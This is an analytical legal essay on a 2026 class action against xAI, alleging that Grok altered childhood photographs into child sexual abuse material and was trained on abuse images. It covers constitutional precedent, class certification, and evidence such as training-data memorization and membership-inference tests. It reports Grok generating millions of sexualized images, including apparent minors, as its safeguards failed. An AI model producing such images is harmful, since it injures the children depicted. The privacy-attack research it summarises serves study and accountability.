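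Even if an image meets the definition, the First Amendment may prevent Congress from banning it. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that child pornography made with real children has no constitutional protection, whether or not it is obscene. Obscenity is a narrower category, limited to material that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious value as a whole. The Court reasoned that producing child pornography abuses children and that circulating it harms them again. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possession, even at home.

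Congress added branches (B) and (C) in 1996, as personal computers and the internet spread. The first version of branch (B) covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor. That included images of young-looking adult actors as well as computer-generated children, and an adult-entertainment trade association challenged it.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban because it was too broad, covering images that were neither obscene nor the product of child abuse. The ban could have punished people for owning acclaimed films about teenage sexuality that contained no child actors. The Court also struck down a separate ban on sexual material whose marketing suggested that it showed minors. It didn't rule on branch (C) because nobody had challenged it. But the justices observed that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of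 real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*.

In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and narrowed the conduct that branch (B) covers. It also gave defendants a defense to most section 2252A charges if no real minor was used to make the picture, except for pictures under branch (C). These changes reduced the constitutional problem, but the revised branch (B) remains open to challenge when the child is invented and the picture isn't obscene, because the Court had already rejected the idea that lawful images lose their protection by looking like unlawful ones.

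### Altered images of real children

*Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit decision on Masha's Law, is the closest civil precedent for Jane Doe 1's claim over new images. According to Judge Sutton's opinion, Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, testified for people facing child pornography charges. In 2004 he displayed pictures he had altered of two young girls in two Ohio court proceedings and a federal trial in Oklahoma to show that a viewer couldn't tell whether a child in such a picture had really been abused.

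The FBI searched Boland's home. In 2007 he admitted possessing child pornography under branch (C), as part of an agreement with prosecutors that diverted his case from trial, and he published an apology in a local bar journal. The girls and their guardians then sued him under Masha's Law and section 2252A(f). The trial judge first ruled that the statutes exempted expert witnesses, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. The judge then awarded the girls $300,000 in total, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the award in 2012.

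Masha's Law alone supported the award. Sutton reasoned that the fixed minimum was meant to spare victims a damages hearing that could "inflict fresh wounds". He also rejected Boland's argument that an altered image harms a child only if she learns about it while still a minor, because making the image and first showing it to others was enough to harm her.

Doe's case may not be as simple. Boland conceded that he had broken the law and that the girls were victims, so the court didn't have to decide what he knew. Sutton's opinion is also unclear on whether an adult can sue over a crime that took place after her childhood. He wrote that the victim must be a minor at the time of the crime, but he also suggested that a child abused in a video might have a claim against someone who sold a copy twenty years later. The second remark is close to Doe's situation. The court didn't need either remark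 to decide the case, because Boland's victims were still children when he altered their photographs.

The Sixth Circuit agreed with the Second Circuit on the First Amendment. Judge Restani had written for the Second Circuit in *US v. Hotaling* (2011) that the basic question is whether an image affects the interests of an actual minor. John Hotaling had put the faces of six girls onto the bodies of adult women. There was no evidence that he had distributed the pictures, but he had labeled many with the girls' real names and formatted some for a website. The court held that the Constitution did not protect the pictures. It was particularly concerned that he had prepared some for publication, so the decision is somewhat less useful against a person who keeps such pictures entirely to himself.

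The main objection to these rulings rests on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a Supreme Court case about videos of animal cruelty. The Court described child pornography as a "special case" because its market is tied to the abuse of children. If that tie is the only reason for denying First Amendment protection, a sexual picture made from an innocent photograph should be protected, since nobody abused a child to make it.

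The Eighth Circuit, the court most sympathetic to this argument, accepted it in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), which concerned a girl's face on an adult's body. The court distinguished its earlier decision in *United States v. Bach* (2005), where the body was also a child's. It still upheld Anderson's conviction for distributing the picture, because it found that the law satisfied strict scrutiny, the demanding test for restrictions on protected speech.

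The Fifth Circuit rejected the objection altogether in *Mecham*. Clifford Mecham had made more than 30,000 files by adding his granddaughters' faces to pornography, and prosecutors charged him only with possession. Judge Costa acknowledged that neither the Second nor the Sixth Circuit had considered *Stevens*, but he didn't think a brief passage in a case about depictions of animal cruelty had overturned decades of concern for children's reputations and emotional well-being. He also noted that the ban on lascivious exhibitions has long covered pictures of children who weren't being abused at the time. If only records of abuse lacked protection, much of the ordinary law on child pornography would be unconstitutional too. This is the better argument, and it applies equally to a body generated by software, because the harm comes from the child's recognizable face.

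The Ninth Circuit came close to the same conclusion in *Shoemaker*, where two of the pictures were allegedly altered. Pregerson wrote that such images exploit the children in them and harm them psychologically. But the case was a challenge to a state conviction, so the court had to decide only whether the Supreme Court had clearly established that altered images are protected, and it found that the Supreme Court had not. As Costa noted, *Shoemaker* is therefore not a direct holding that they are unprotected. It gives a judge in San Jose strong reasoning to follow but not a binding rule.

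For Doe, the constitutional risk is small. A new picture that preserves part of the record of her abuse would probably be unprotected even under the Eighth Circuit's view. If it preserves only her face, most appeals courts that have decided the question have ruled for people in her position. If someone altered a child's clothed photograph to show explicit nudity, that child could rely on the same decisions, provided that the picture is lascivious. The current definition doesn't cover ordinary swimwear pictures, so they don't raise this constitutional question, and Congress would struggle to extend the ban to them because even simple nudity is protected.

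### Invented children and the *Anderegg* ruling

On 25 August 2026, the day before Doe sued, the Seventh Circuit ruled on sexual images of children who don't exist. According to the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic pictures and sent some to a minor. They charged him under section 1466A, a separate statute on obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor is imaginary. The government conceded that the pictures didn't show a real child.

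The trial judge had dismissed only the charge of possession, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court had held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, and *Osborne* had made an exception for images of real children to protect those children. The government argued that the exception should also cover images of invented children. It said that offenders use such pictures to groom victims, that the pictures normalize abuse and sustain the market for real images, and that investigators increasingly can't tell the two apart. The Seventh Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying that decision to current technology but considered themselves bound by it.

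The ruling is narrow, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment defense from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, because obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. An obscene picture of a child therefore isn't lawful to publish just because the child is invented. If the picture isn't obscene, the 2002 decision gives it much broader protection.

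*Anderegg* is of little help to xAI because it concerned a man who had pictures at home, whereas Doe is a real person suing a company. The Seventh Circuit also noted that the Supreme Court had treated altered images of real children separately.

A concurring opinion by Judge Lee, which Judge Kolar joined, could eventually matter more. Lee noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. Demand for AI-generated images might therefore create demand for real abuse images to train models on, which wasn't true of the computer-generated pictures of 2002. This would revive one of the reasons for banning possession in *Osborne*, even where the child in the finished picture is imaginary. The government hadn't raised the argument, and Lee considered the record too limited to decide it.

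## Who the class would include and whether a court could certify it

The federal definition of child pornography also limits Doe's proposed class. As Hetzscholdt paraphrases it, the class consists of "US persons" depicted in a childhood picture or video that Grok turned into material meeting that definition. The complaint's exact wording may differ, but each requirement in this version excludes some people.

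Limiting the class to US persons excludes children in other countries, although people used Grok worldwide and Masha's Law doesn't require a victim to be American. Class lawyers often limit classes this way because a foreign court might not treat a US class judgment as final, so foreign members who lost could sue again at home. The phrase "US persons" could mean citizens, residents or both.

The source image must show the person as a minor, but her present age doesn't matter, so Doe can belong to the class as an adult. The class excludes a woman who was already an adult in the source image, even if Grok made her look like a child. Grok must also have altered the image, which excludes pictures made with other companies' tools and could cause a dispute over independent apps that license xAI's model. The altered image must be child pornography, which excludes most swimwear pictures.

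Neither Hetzscholdt nor the press reports mention a subclass or a start or end date, but Grok's history gives a rough start date. According to the March suit's *Class Action Complaint*, Grok couldn't handle images when xAI announced it in November 2023, and xAI added its own image generator in December 2024.

### People whose images were only used for training

One of Doe's lawyers, Sarah London of the law firm Girard Sharp, has described what sounds like a different class, made up of people whose images were in the training data. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, she accused xAI of training on "the abuse images of every other survivor in this class". But a court would use the definition in the complaint, which in Hetzscholdt's version depends on whether Grok altered a person's images and doesn't mention training.

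If that is right, the class excludes a survivor whose old images xAI trained on but never turned into new ones. She would get no share of any damages, although an order to destroy illegal training files would help her too. A defeat for the class wouldn't bind her, and she could still sue on her own. But the class action wouldn't pause her deadline for suing, because under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974) it does so only for people in the proposed class. This matters only for her claim under section 2252A(f), since Masha's Law has no deadline.

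The wording could also prevent Doe from representing the class, because a representative must be a member. If a user gave Grok one of her old images and Grok changed it, she is plainly a member. But if Grok produced her likeness only from what it had learned in training, xAI could argue that it never "altered" an image of her. Her lawyers could avoid that argument by amending the definition to cover images that Grok altered or generated.

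### How many people, and how much money

CyberScoop reports that the complaint puts the size of the class in the "thousands". The best-known evidence of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in 11 days, including about 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Each of the 20,000 images in the Center's random sample represents about 231 of the 4.62 million posts, so the estimate for children rests on roughly 100 sampled images. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in sampling, is fairly wide, at 17,099 to 30,039. It doesn't account for errors in judging age, such as counting a 19-year-old who looked 16.

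Multiplying 23,338 by the $150,000 available under Masha's Law gives about $3.5 billion, or between $2.6 billion and $4.5 billion across the interval, but none of these figures is an estimate of what xAI might owe.

The main problem is that the researchers counted images, while the statute most likely awards the fixed sum of $150,000 once per person. The March plaintiff who alleges about 7,000 images would receive $1.05 billion if the sum were paid per image, but only $150,000 if it were paid per person. Many of the images the Center counted may also not qualify as child pornography, and some may show adults who look young, invented children, or children outside the United States.

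Suppose the images averaged five per child, a quarter of the children were in the United States, and a quarter of those appeared in at least one picture that met the federal definition. That would leave about 292 people and $43.8 million. These assumptions are made up, and others would give very different totals.

The estimate also misses people because it covers only 11 days and only what Grok posted publicly on X. It leaves out pictures that users made privately in the Grok app and traded elsewhere. It is decent evidence that the class is large, but a court couldn't use it to determine the class's size.

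### The tests of Rule 23

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, every class must meet four requirements: numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. A class seeking damages must also show that common questions "predominate" over individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. In *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff must prove each requirement is more likely than not satisfied, so Doe will need evidence for all of them.

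Numerosity means the class is too large for everyone to join one ordinary lawsuit. Judges often accept a class of about 40 members. Doe should meet this requirement easily, since 1% of the Center's estimate would be 233 images, and the class needs only a modest number of victims.

The Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that commonality requires the members' claims to depend on a question that the court can answer for all of them at once. A shared grievance isn't enough. Doe has several such questions, including whether xAI or the user "produces" a picture that Grok makes on request, and what xAI's staff knew about Grok's ability to sexualize photographs of children. xAI built one product and set its safeguards centrally, so the answers shouldn't vary much from member to member.

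### Whether Doe is typical

Typicality requires the representative's claim to arise from the same conduct as the other class members' claims and to rest on the same legal theory. Under *Hanon v. Dataproducts* (1992), the Ninth Circuit also considers whether she faces unusual defenses that could become the focus of the case.

Strangers had traded Doe's images for years, whereas a teenager whose school photograph someone fed into Grok may have had no sexual images in circulation. xAI could argue that Doe's distress comes mostly from the original abuse and the earlier trading, but it couldn't argue that against the teenager.

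This difference probably wouldn't prevent a court from certifying a class for the claim over new images. Both say that Grok turned a picture of them as children into child pornography, and both must prove the same crime. If the class takes the fixed $150,000, nobody has to measure how much of Doe's suffering came from Grok, although each member must still show some personal injury. There are also other survivors in Doe's position. Her complaint alleges that offenders discussed online how to make AI-generated images of her and other known victims.

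The age condition in Masha's Law is a bigger problem. xAI can argue that Doe has no claim because she was an adult when Grok made the pictures. That argument fails against class members who are still children, but their case could be delayed while the court resolves it. Relying on section 2252A(f) instead would avoid that dispute but bring back the problem of measuring Doe's losses.

Doe's training claim looks atypical because a teenager whose photograph was never in the training data gains little from proof that Doe's was. That teenager might use evidence that xAI trained on abuse images to show that the company was reckless, but she doesn't need it to win.

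A judge worried about these differences could divide the class into subclasses, such as adults and children, each with its own representative. Doe's lawyers could also add a plaintiff whose ordinary photograph Grok altered. CyberScoop reports that other anonymous people are already suing with Doe, though most reports mention only her.

### Adequacy

Adequacy concerns conflicts of interest and the competence of the lawyers. The competence of Doe's lawyers, who include Margaret Mabie of Marsh Law Firm, is unlikely to be a problem, but class members could have conflicting interests over damages. A member who could prove very large losses would want her actual damages, whereas most others would prefer $150,000 without having to testify. If Doe chose the fixed sum for everyone, she would give up the worst-affected members' claims to actual damages. Those members could leave the class and sue alone,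 provided they found out in time.

### Whether common questions predominate

Predominance is the hardest test for Doe. Whether a picture is child pornography can depend on the pose, the focus and what it reveals, so a jury might have to consider pictures one at a time. Each class member would also have to be the person shown, and the source image would have to date from her childhood.

Certification depends even more on what kind of knowledge the statutes require, so a court will have to decide that first. If Doe can prove that xAI acted "knowingly" through evidence about the company as a whole, such as internal warnings that Grok was making these pictures, one trial could settle the point for everyone. If the law requires proof that someone at xAI knew about each picture, the court would need thousands of separate inquiries.

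Some class members may not have a claim that a federal court can hear. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that every class member must have suffered concrete harm to recover damages. It ruled against 6,332 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists, because the company hadn't sent those files to anyone. xAI could argue that people whose altered images never left one user's account are in the same position. The comparison is weak, because Grok had already delivered the image to the user, a third party. *Doe v. Boland*, the Sixth Circuit case on altered stock photographs, supports treating that delivery as harm in itself.

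xAI can also object that the definition is circular. Courts dislike a "fail-safe" class, which includes only people who are entitled to win, because members who lose simply drop out of it and can sue again. Doe's definition partly has this flaw, since a person belongs only if her picture is child pornography. But it doesn't include xAI's knowledge, so members could belong and still lose. A looser definition, such as sexually explicit images made from childhood photographs, would remove most of the objection.

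The last question is whether a class action is better than separate suits. Class actions are most useful when each claim is too small to pay for a lawyer, and $150,000 plus legal fees is not a small claim. Some families are already suing alone, and Potts Law Firm announced its fourth such case against xAI in August. But many victims are children, or don't want to relive the abuse in a case of their own, and thousands of separate trials would repeat the same evidence about how xAI built Grok.

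A damages class is therefore possible but far from certain. Doe has an encouraging precedent in *Doe v. MindGeek* (2023), where a federal judge in another California district certified a class of people who had appeared as minors on Pornhub and related sites. That case also focused on company-wide practices. But it didn't involve altered pictures, so the judge didn't have to ask how a machine had changed each one.

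If the court won't certify a damages class, Doe could ask for a class that seeks only an injunction, which doesn't need to pass the predominance test. Or the judge could certify particular issues, such as whether xAI counts as the producer of Grok's pictures, and leave each member to prove the rest separately.

### Finding the members

The Ninth Circuit held in *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017) that a plaintiff doesn't have to show in advance that class members will be easy to identify. But if the court certifies a damages class, Rule 23 requires the best notice practicable, including individual notice to members whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort.

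xAI's records would be an obvious place to start, since they may link an uploaded photograph to the picture Grok made from it. They would normally identify the user, though, and not the child. A search by hash value could find old abuse images that users uploaded but would miss an ordinary family photograph.

xAI's reports to NCMEC may not fill the gap. The March plaintiffs allege, according to Lieff Cabraser, that NCMEC found 90% of xAI's reports unusable by police because they lacked information about the user. In one plaintiff's case, the company allegedly sent the original photograph and none of the images Grok had made from it.

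The safest method would keep the pictures away from the lawyers. NCMEC and the police already handle this material and know many victims. They could compare xAI's files with their own records and send notices through the channels victims use now. A neutral administrator could then receive claims under code numbers, with names sealed from the public. In the January suit that Kim reported, the court let the plaintiffs remain pseudonymous, which suggests that judges in this district take the danger of exposure seriously.

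Even a careful notice could hurt someone who doesn't know the images exist and would learn of them from a letter about a lawsuit. Some survivors have also chosen not to receive notices. The court could respect that choice by advertising the case publicly and letting people come forward. This would reach fewer members and would miss children whom nobody has identified.

### The March suit and its class

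The three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, one as an adult and two through guardians. They say a man altered their photographs and traded the results online for sexual material of other minors. According to Lieff Cabraser, police have since arrested him.

Their complaint had 13 counts, all on behalf of the class. Three relied on Masha's Law, for production, distribution and possession. One relied on the federal trafficking statute, which allows suits against anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture they knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. Two relied on California statutes, and seven were common-law claims such as negligence, defective design, infliction of emotional distress and public nuisance. Lieff Cabraser described the class as people in the United States who were minors in real images that Grok had altered into "sexualized images or videos", and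 estimated that it had thousands of members.

The July amendment replaced this with two nationwide classes, one against xAI and one against Stability AI, each with a Tennessee subclass. It also changed the original plaintiffs' account of the app. The new complaint says the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). If the app used only those tools, the three teenagers couldn't represent a class against xAI, and the two plaintiffs who joined in July would have to do so. Neither is from Tennessee, so the Tennessee subclass against xAI might have no representative.

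*Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (Chen, 2026) reported in mid-August that a "fourth party" was taking legal action over images based on her childhood photographs. She is probably one of the plaintiffs added in July.

### What happens when classes overlap

The January suit has the broadest class. As first filed, it covered everyone Grok had depicted in a sexualized image without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government.

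| | January suit | March suit | August suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | Any age | The person as a minor | The person as a minor |
| Result | A sexualized image | Sexually explicit content | Child pornography as federal law defines it |
| Tool | Grok | Grok, or apps built on Stability AI's models | Grok |
| Subclass | South Carolina | Tennessee | None reported |

A 15-year-old whose photograph Grok made sexually explicit could belong to all three classes. Doe seems to fit the March class, because her old images are real images of her as a minor. Almost everyone in the August class may also belong to the March class, so Doe mainly adds her allegation about training, which her class definition leaves out.

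Proposed classes can overlap at first because they bind nobody. Judges in the same district can assign related cases to one judge, consolidate them, or pause one while another proceeds. They can also appoint interim class counsel, lawyers who represent the proposed class before certification, to stop rival firms from competing for control. Berger Montague says it holds that position in the January suit. On the day Doe sued, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that two firms, apparently Lieff Cabraser and Beasley Allen, were asking to lead litigation in San Jose over such images.

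The main danger for class members is a settlement. xAI could negotiate with whichever lawyers would accept the least, and the first approved settlement would bind everyone in that class who didn't opt out. A settlement can also release claims that nobody pleaded, if they rest on the same facts. Bloomberg Government's summary of the January complaint lists no claim under Masha's Law, but a broad settlement of that suit could still release one. A child who might have recovered $150,000 under that law could be left with a much smaller payment meant for adults.

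The judge must find any settlement fair before approving it, and Doe's lawyers could object or ask the court to exclude child pornography claims. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement partly because the same representatives had bargained for both people who were already sick and people who might become sick later. Children with federal claims and adults without them have a similar conflict, which is a good reason to give the children their own representatives and lawyers in any joint negotiation.

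## Whether Grok was trained on the plaintiff's images

Little public evidence so far supports Doe's allegation that Grok was trained on her images. In Hetzscholdt's paraphrase, the complaint alleges that xAI used a dataset containing images of her whose hashes, or identifying codes, child-protection groups already hold. Ars Technica, the technology news site that published the complaint, reported that the complaint gives little detail to support this. Reporters who covered the case don't name the dataset, say when xAI acquired it, or mention a witness who found her images in it.

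The complaint's wording is also less specific than the headlines. According to the Irish Examiner, it states that Grok made the new pictures "using real images of Plaintiff and class members". That would be true if xAI trained Grok on those images or if a user uploaded one and asked Grok to alter it. Another passage, which Gizmodo quoted, starts with "If such material entered training", so the lawyers probably could not yet show that it had.

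Doe may be making two training claims. The Irish Examiner reported that her lawyers accuse xAI of taking in CSAM of her after new images appeared publicly. That is separate from the claim that the old files were in the training data from the start, and proving one wouldn't prove the other. Only training on the older images could help explain how Grok made its first new picture of her.

According to Doe's lawyers, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the hash values of known images to find AI-generated CSAM of her on X. Only a near copy would match, so someone most likely gave Grok a known image and Grok changed part of it. Grok could also have reproduced an image from its training data, but that is rarer. A match is therefore good evidence that the new image came from a known one, but weak evidence that Grok was trained on it.

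### Images scraped from the web

Developers gather most of their training images with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy what they find. When xAI launched its image generator in December 2024, it said it had trained the model on billions of examples from the internet. Its current terms still allow such training, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies. xAI acknowledged in an older version of its *Privacy Policy* that public data could include sensitive personal information.

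xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is more specific. The company says its crawler collected text, images, video and audio between January 2024 and June 2026, from educational, scientific, government and "general-interest" sources, among others. Nothing in that description suggests that xAI went looking for abuse images. But "general-interest" could cover almost any website, and offenders also post on ordinary ones. Grok 4.5 is also newer than the model behind the surge of sexualized images in January, and Grok's image generator may have had a different training set.

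Whether Grok was trained on the plaintiff's images depends largely on how xAI filtered what it collected. In its 2025 model card for Grok 4, the company said it removed duplicates and used classifiers, programs that sort content by type, to improve quality and safety. It didn't say there whether it checked images against lists of known CSAM. The January plaintiffs allege that xAI doesn't use standard methods to remove sexual and abuse content, according to Bloomberg Government. They argue that Grok couldn't make the deepfakes if xAI used those methods, but that doesn't follow, because a model can learn about nudity from lawful pictures of adults.

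Web scraping has brought abuse images into a major dataset before. In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He chose which links to check based on LAION's scores for explicit content, then used PhotoDNA to compare the images with known CSAM. He also searched for pictures similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre helped verify the results.

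Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected were CSAM, or about one in every 1.8 million, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and PhotoDNA finds only known images.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and researchers. It couldn't recall copies that others had already made or undo the training of models built on them.

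In the March suit, Lieff Cabraser accuses Stability AI of using a dataset "known to contain CSAM", almost certainly LAION-5B. Nobody has linked LAION-5B to xAI or shown that it contained Doe's images. xAI released its own image generator a year after LAION withdrew the dataset, although it could have obtained an older copy. LAION-5B makes Doe's allegation plausible in general, but it isn't evidence against xAI.

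### Public posts on X

xAI also has access to X, where Doe's lawyers say the new images appeared. On its help page for Grok, X tells users that they can control whether xAI trains on their public data, and that making an account private also keeps its posts out of training. Switzerland's data protection regulator, the FDPIC, found that X used public posts to train Grok by default and had offered an opt-out since 16 July 2024. The regulator accepted that this complied with Swiss law.

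According to CyberScoop, the complaint argues that xAI's terms treat everything posted on X as training material, so Grok likely took in any CSAM posted there over the past year. The terms permit xAI to use public posts, but that doesn't prove it used any particular one. X may have deleted an image before xAI collected it, a filter may have excluded it, or xAI may have used the post's text without its picture.

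The opt-out gives Doe little protection, however, because the account holder controls it. If a stranger posted her image, the stranger decided whether xAI could train on it.

Grok can also search public X posts while it answers a question, according to xAI's *Consumer FAQs*. A post found that way can affect the answer without changing the model, so proof that Grok could find a picture on X wouldn't prove that xAI trained on it. Doe would need to show that the picture was on X when xAI collected its data, that it passed any filters, and that xAI used it to train an image model.

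### Grok's own pictures

Under the complaint's feedback theory, Grok's outputs go back into its training data. The published terms allow this. X's help page permits training on users' posts, their inputs to Grok and its results, and Hetzscholdt reports that xAI's FAQ similarly lets the company train on consumers' prompts and Grok's responses.

The images people upload to Grok may matter more to Doe than the images it generates. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes an xAI policy that counts uploaded files and images as user content. If someone uploaded an old abuse image of Doe for Grok to alter, xAI could have ended up with both the original and the altered version. Her old images could then have entered a later training set fairly directly, without a web crawl. In December 2025, CRFM, which grades AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI a zero on disclosure of the main sources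 of the user data in its training.

According to Gizmodo, the complaint treats the feedback as automatic, with every piece of CSAM Grok posted going back into the model. The terms don't establish that. Developers usually select the outputs they train on, partly because indiscriminate reuse can make a model worse, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A few pictures among billions would have little effect on the model. But Grok produced millions of sexualized images during the surge, so the effect could have been larger if xAI reused its outputs without a good filter.

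### Why a likeness isn't proof

If Grok makes a picture that clearly shows Doe as a child, the likeness may come from a photograph that a user supplied. Or Grok may have learned her face from an innocent childhood photograph and learned about sexual content from pictures of other people. Thiel made a similar point about LAION-5B. He thought the abuse images in it probably influenced models trained on it, but recognized that a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex.

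A likeness can also be a coincidence, especially if the picture shows few distinctive features. Or someone may have made the picture with a different program and wrongly attributed it to Grok, although a Grok post on X would be easy to trace.

The evidence for training would be much stronger if a new picture repeated incidental details of an old one, such as its background, and xAI's logs had no record of anyone uploading the old picture. A model is very unlikely to produce the same details by chance.

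### When a model reproduces a training image

Researchers say an image model has memorized a training image when it reproduces that image, or something very close to it, instead of a new picture in the same style. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorization in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They picked the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. An automated comparison found 94 close copies of training images, and a check by eye raised the total to 109.

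That is about 0.03% of the images they tried, which they had chosen as the most likely to be extracted. Memorization was most common for images that appeared at least 100 times in the data. The researchers extracted none of the 10,000 unusual images they tried on Stable Diffusion, but the same approach recovered three images from Google's Imagen that each appeared only once in its training data.

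These results partly help Doe. Her images have circulated so widely that a careless crawl could have collected many copies of the same picture. Removing duplicates would reduce the risk that Grok could reproduce it, though a simple check can miss cropped or recompressed copies. If Grok did reproduce one of her images without an upload, that would be powerful evidence that it was trained on the image. Failure to reproduce any would prove very little, since models never reproduce the vast majority of their training images.

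Her experts also can't repeat the experiment on their own, because a successful attempt would create an abuse image and federal law has no general exception for researchers. Any such test would have to involve law enforcement.

### Tests for whether an image was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether an existing image was in a model's training set, without generating any images. The tester gives the model the image and measures how well the model predicts it. Models tend to predict images from their training data slightly better than other images, so an unusually low error suggests that the image was in the training set. The tester chooses an error cutoff and reports what share of training images the test correctly flags and what share of other images it wrongly flags.

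The results vary a great deal with the kind of model. Jan Dubiński and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023). With a false-positive rate of 1%, their best methods caught only a few percent of the training images. If a test catches 3% of training images and wrongly flags 1% of other images, a positive result triples the odds that an image was used in training. A 50% chance would rise to 75%, and a 10% chance to 25%.

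Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. xAI described its 2024 image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. Autoregressive models seem to reveal more about their training images than diffusion models do. Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues reported in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) that their test identified more than 85% of one autoregressive model's training images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with less than 7% for diffusion models. They also extracted hundreds of training images.

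The same success is unlikely with Grok. The models in that study were trained repeatedly on just over a million images, whereas xAI says it used billions of examples. A model trained on each image only once or twice usually retains less of it. xAI may also have changed Grok's design since 2024.

Testing many images together works better than testing one. *CDI* (Dubiński et al., 2025) combined weak signals from a whole collection and could tell with more than 99% confidence whether a diffusion model had trained on it, using as few as 70 images. Doe has an advantage because a series of images of her exists. But the method needs similar images known not to be in the training data for comparison, and more access to the model than an ordinary user has.

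Jie Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). Measuring how often a test gives false positives requires knowing how the model would have treated the disputed image if that image had been left out of training, and nobody can find that out without retraining the model. Comparison images are an imperfect substitute because they may differ from the disputed ones in age, quality or subject. Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of proof, including random markers that an owner planted in the data beforehand and near-exact reproduction of a training image. Doe couldn't have planted markers in images that other people traded.

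A judge would therefore have good reason to treat a membership test as supporting evidence at most. Searching the training data itself would be far more reliable.

### California's training-data law

A California law known as AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released to Californians since 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, whether the data contain personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or processed them.

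Even a thorough summary probably wouldn't settle Doe's allegation, because the law doesn't require a searchable list of images and none of its topics specifically concerns illegal content. Her lawyers could use the answers about sources and cleaning to decide what to ask for, but xAI's summary lists only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). Bonta is California's attorney general. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also calls the law too vague. As PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports, the complaint asks whether a developer could comply by naming "the Internet" as a source.

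On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to temporarily block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because they help people decide whether to use a company's model. He also found that xAI hadn't shown that complying would reveal trade secrets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Two AI policy groups and several researchers urged the court to uphold the law, arguing that undisclosed training data can conceal illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The free-speech organization behind Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also filed a brief in favor of transparency. In its commentary on the case, LawAI gives weight to both sides, since companies have a legitimate interest in protecting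 methods that rivals could copy.

The judges heard arguments on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force during the appeal, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional questions open.

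A win for xAI wouldn't stop Doe from seeking the data in her own case. AB 2013 covers what a company must tell the public, but a court can order xAI to hand over evidence to Doe under a confidentiality order. Courts often issue such orders to protect trade secrets, which are seldom a complete excuse for withholding relevant evidence.

### What discovery could establish

The most direct test is to compare xAI's stored training images with the hash values of Doe's known images. NCMEC or another qualified organization could run the search, using perceptual hashing because developers often resize or crop images before training. Some developers store images as compressed numerical codes. If xAI does this, it would have to convert the codes back into pictures before the search.

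A match would show that xAI had the file, but Doe would still need records of which datasets xAI used to train which model. From August to December 2024, Grok generated images with FLUX.1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, so xAI's own training data couldn't explain an image from that period.

If the search finds nothing, the images could still have been in training files that xAI deleted in the ordinary course of business. Lists of the web addresses its crawler visited could then help, since child-protection groups keep records of pages where they have found known images. A matching address wouldn't be conclusive, because the image may have been replaced or removed before the crawler arrived.

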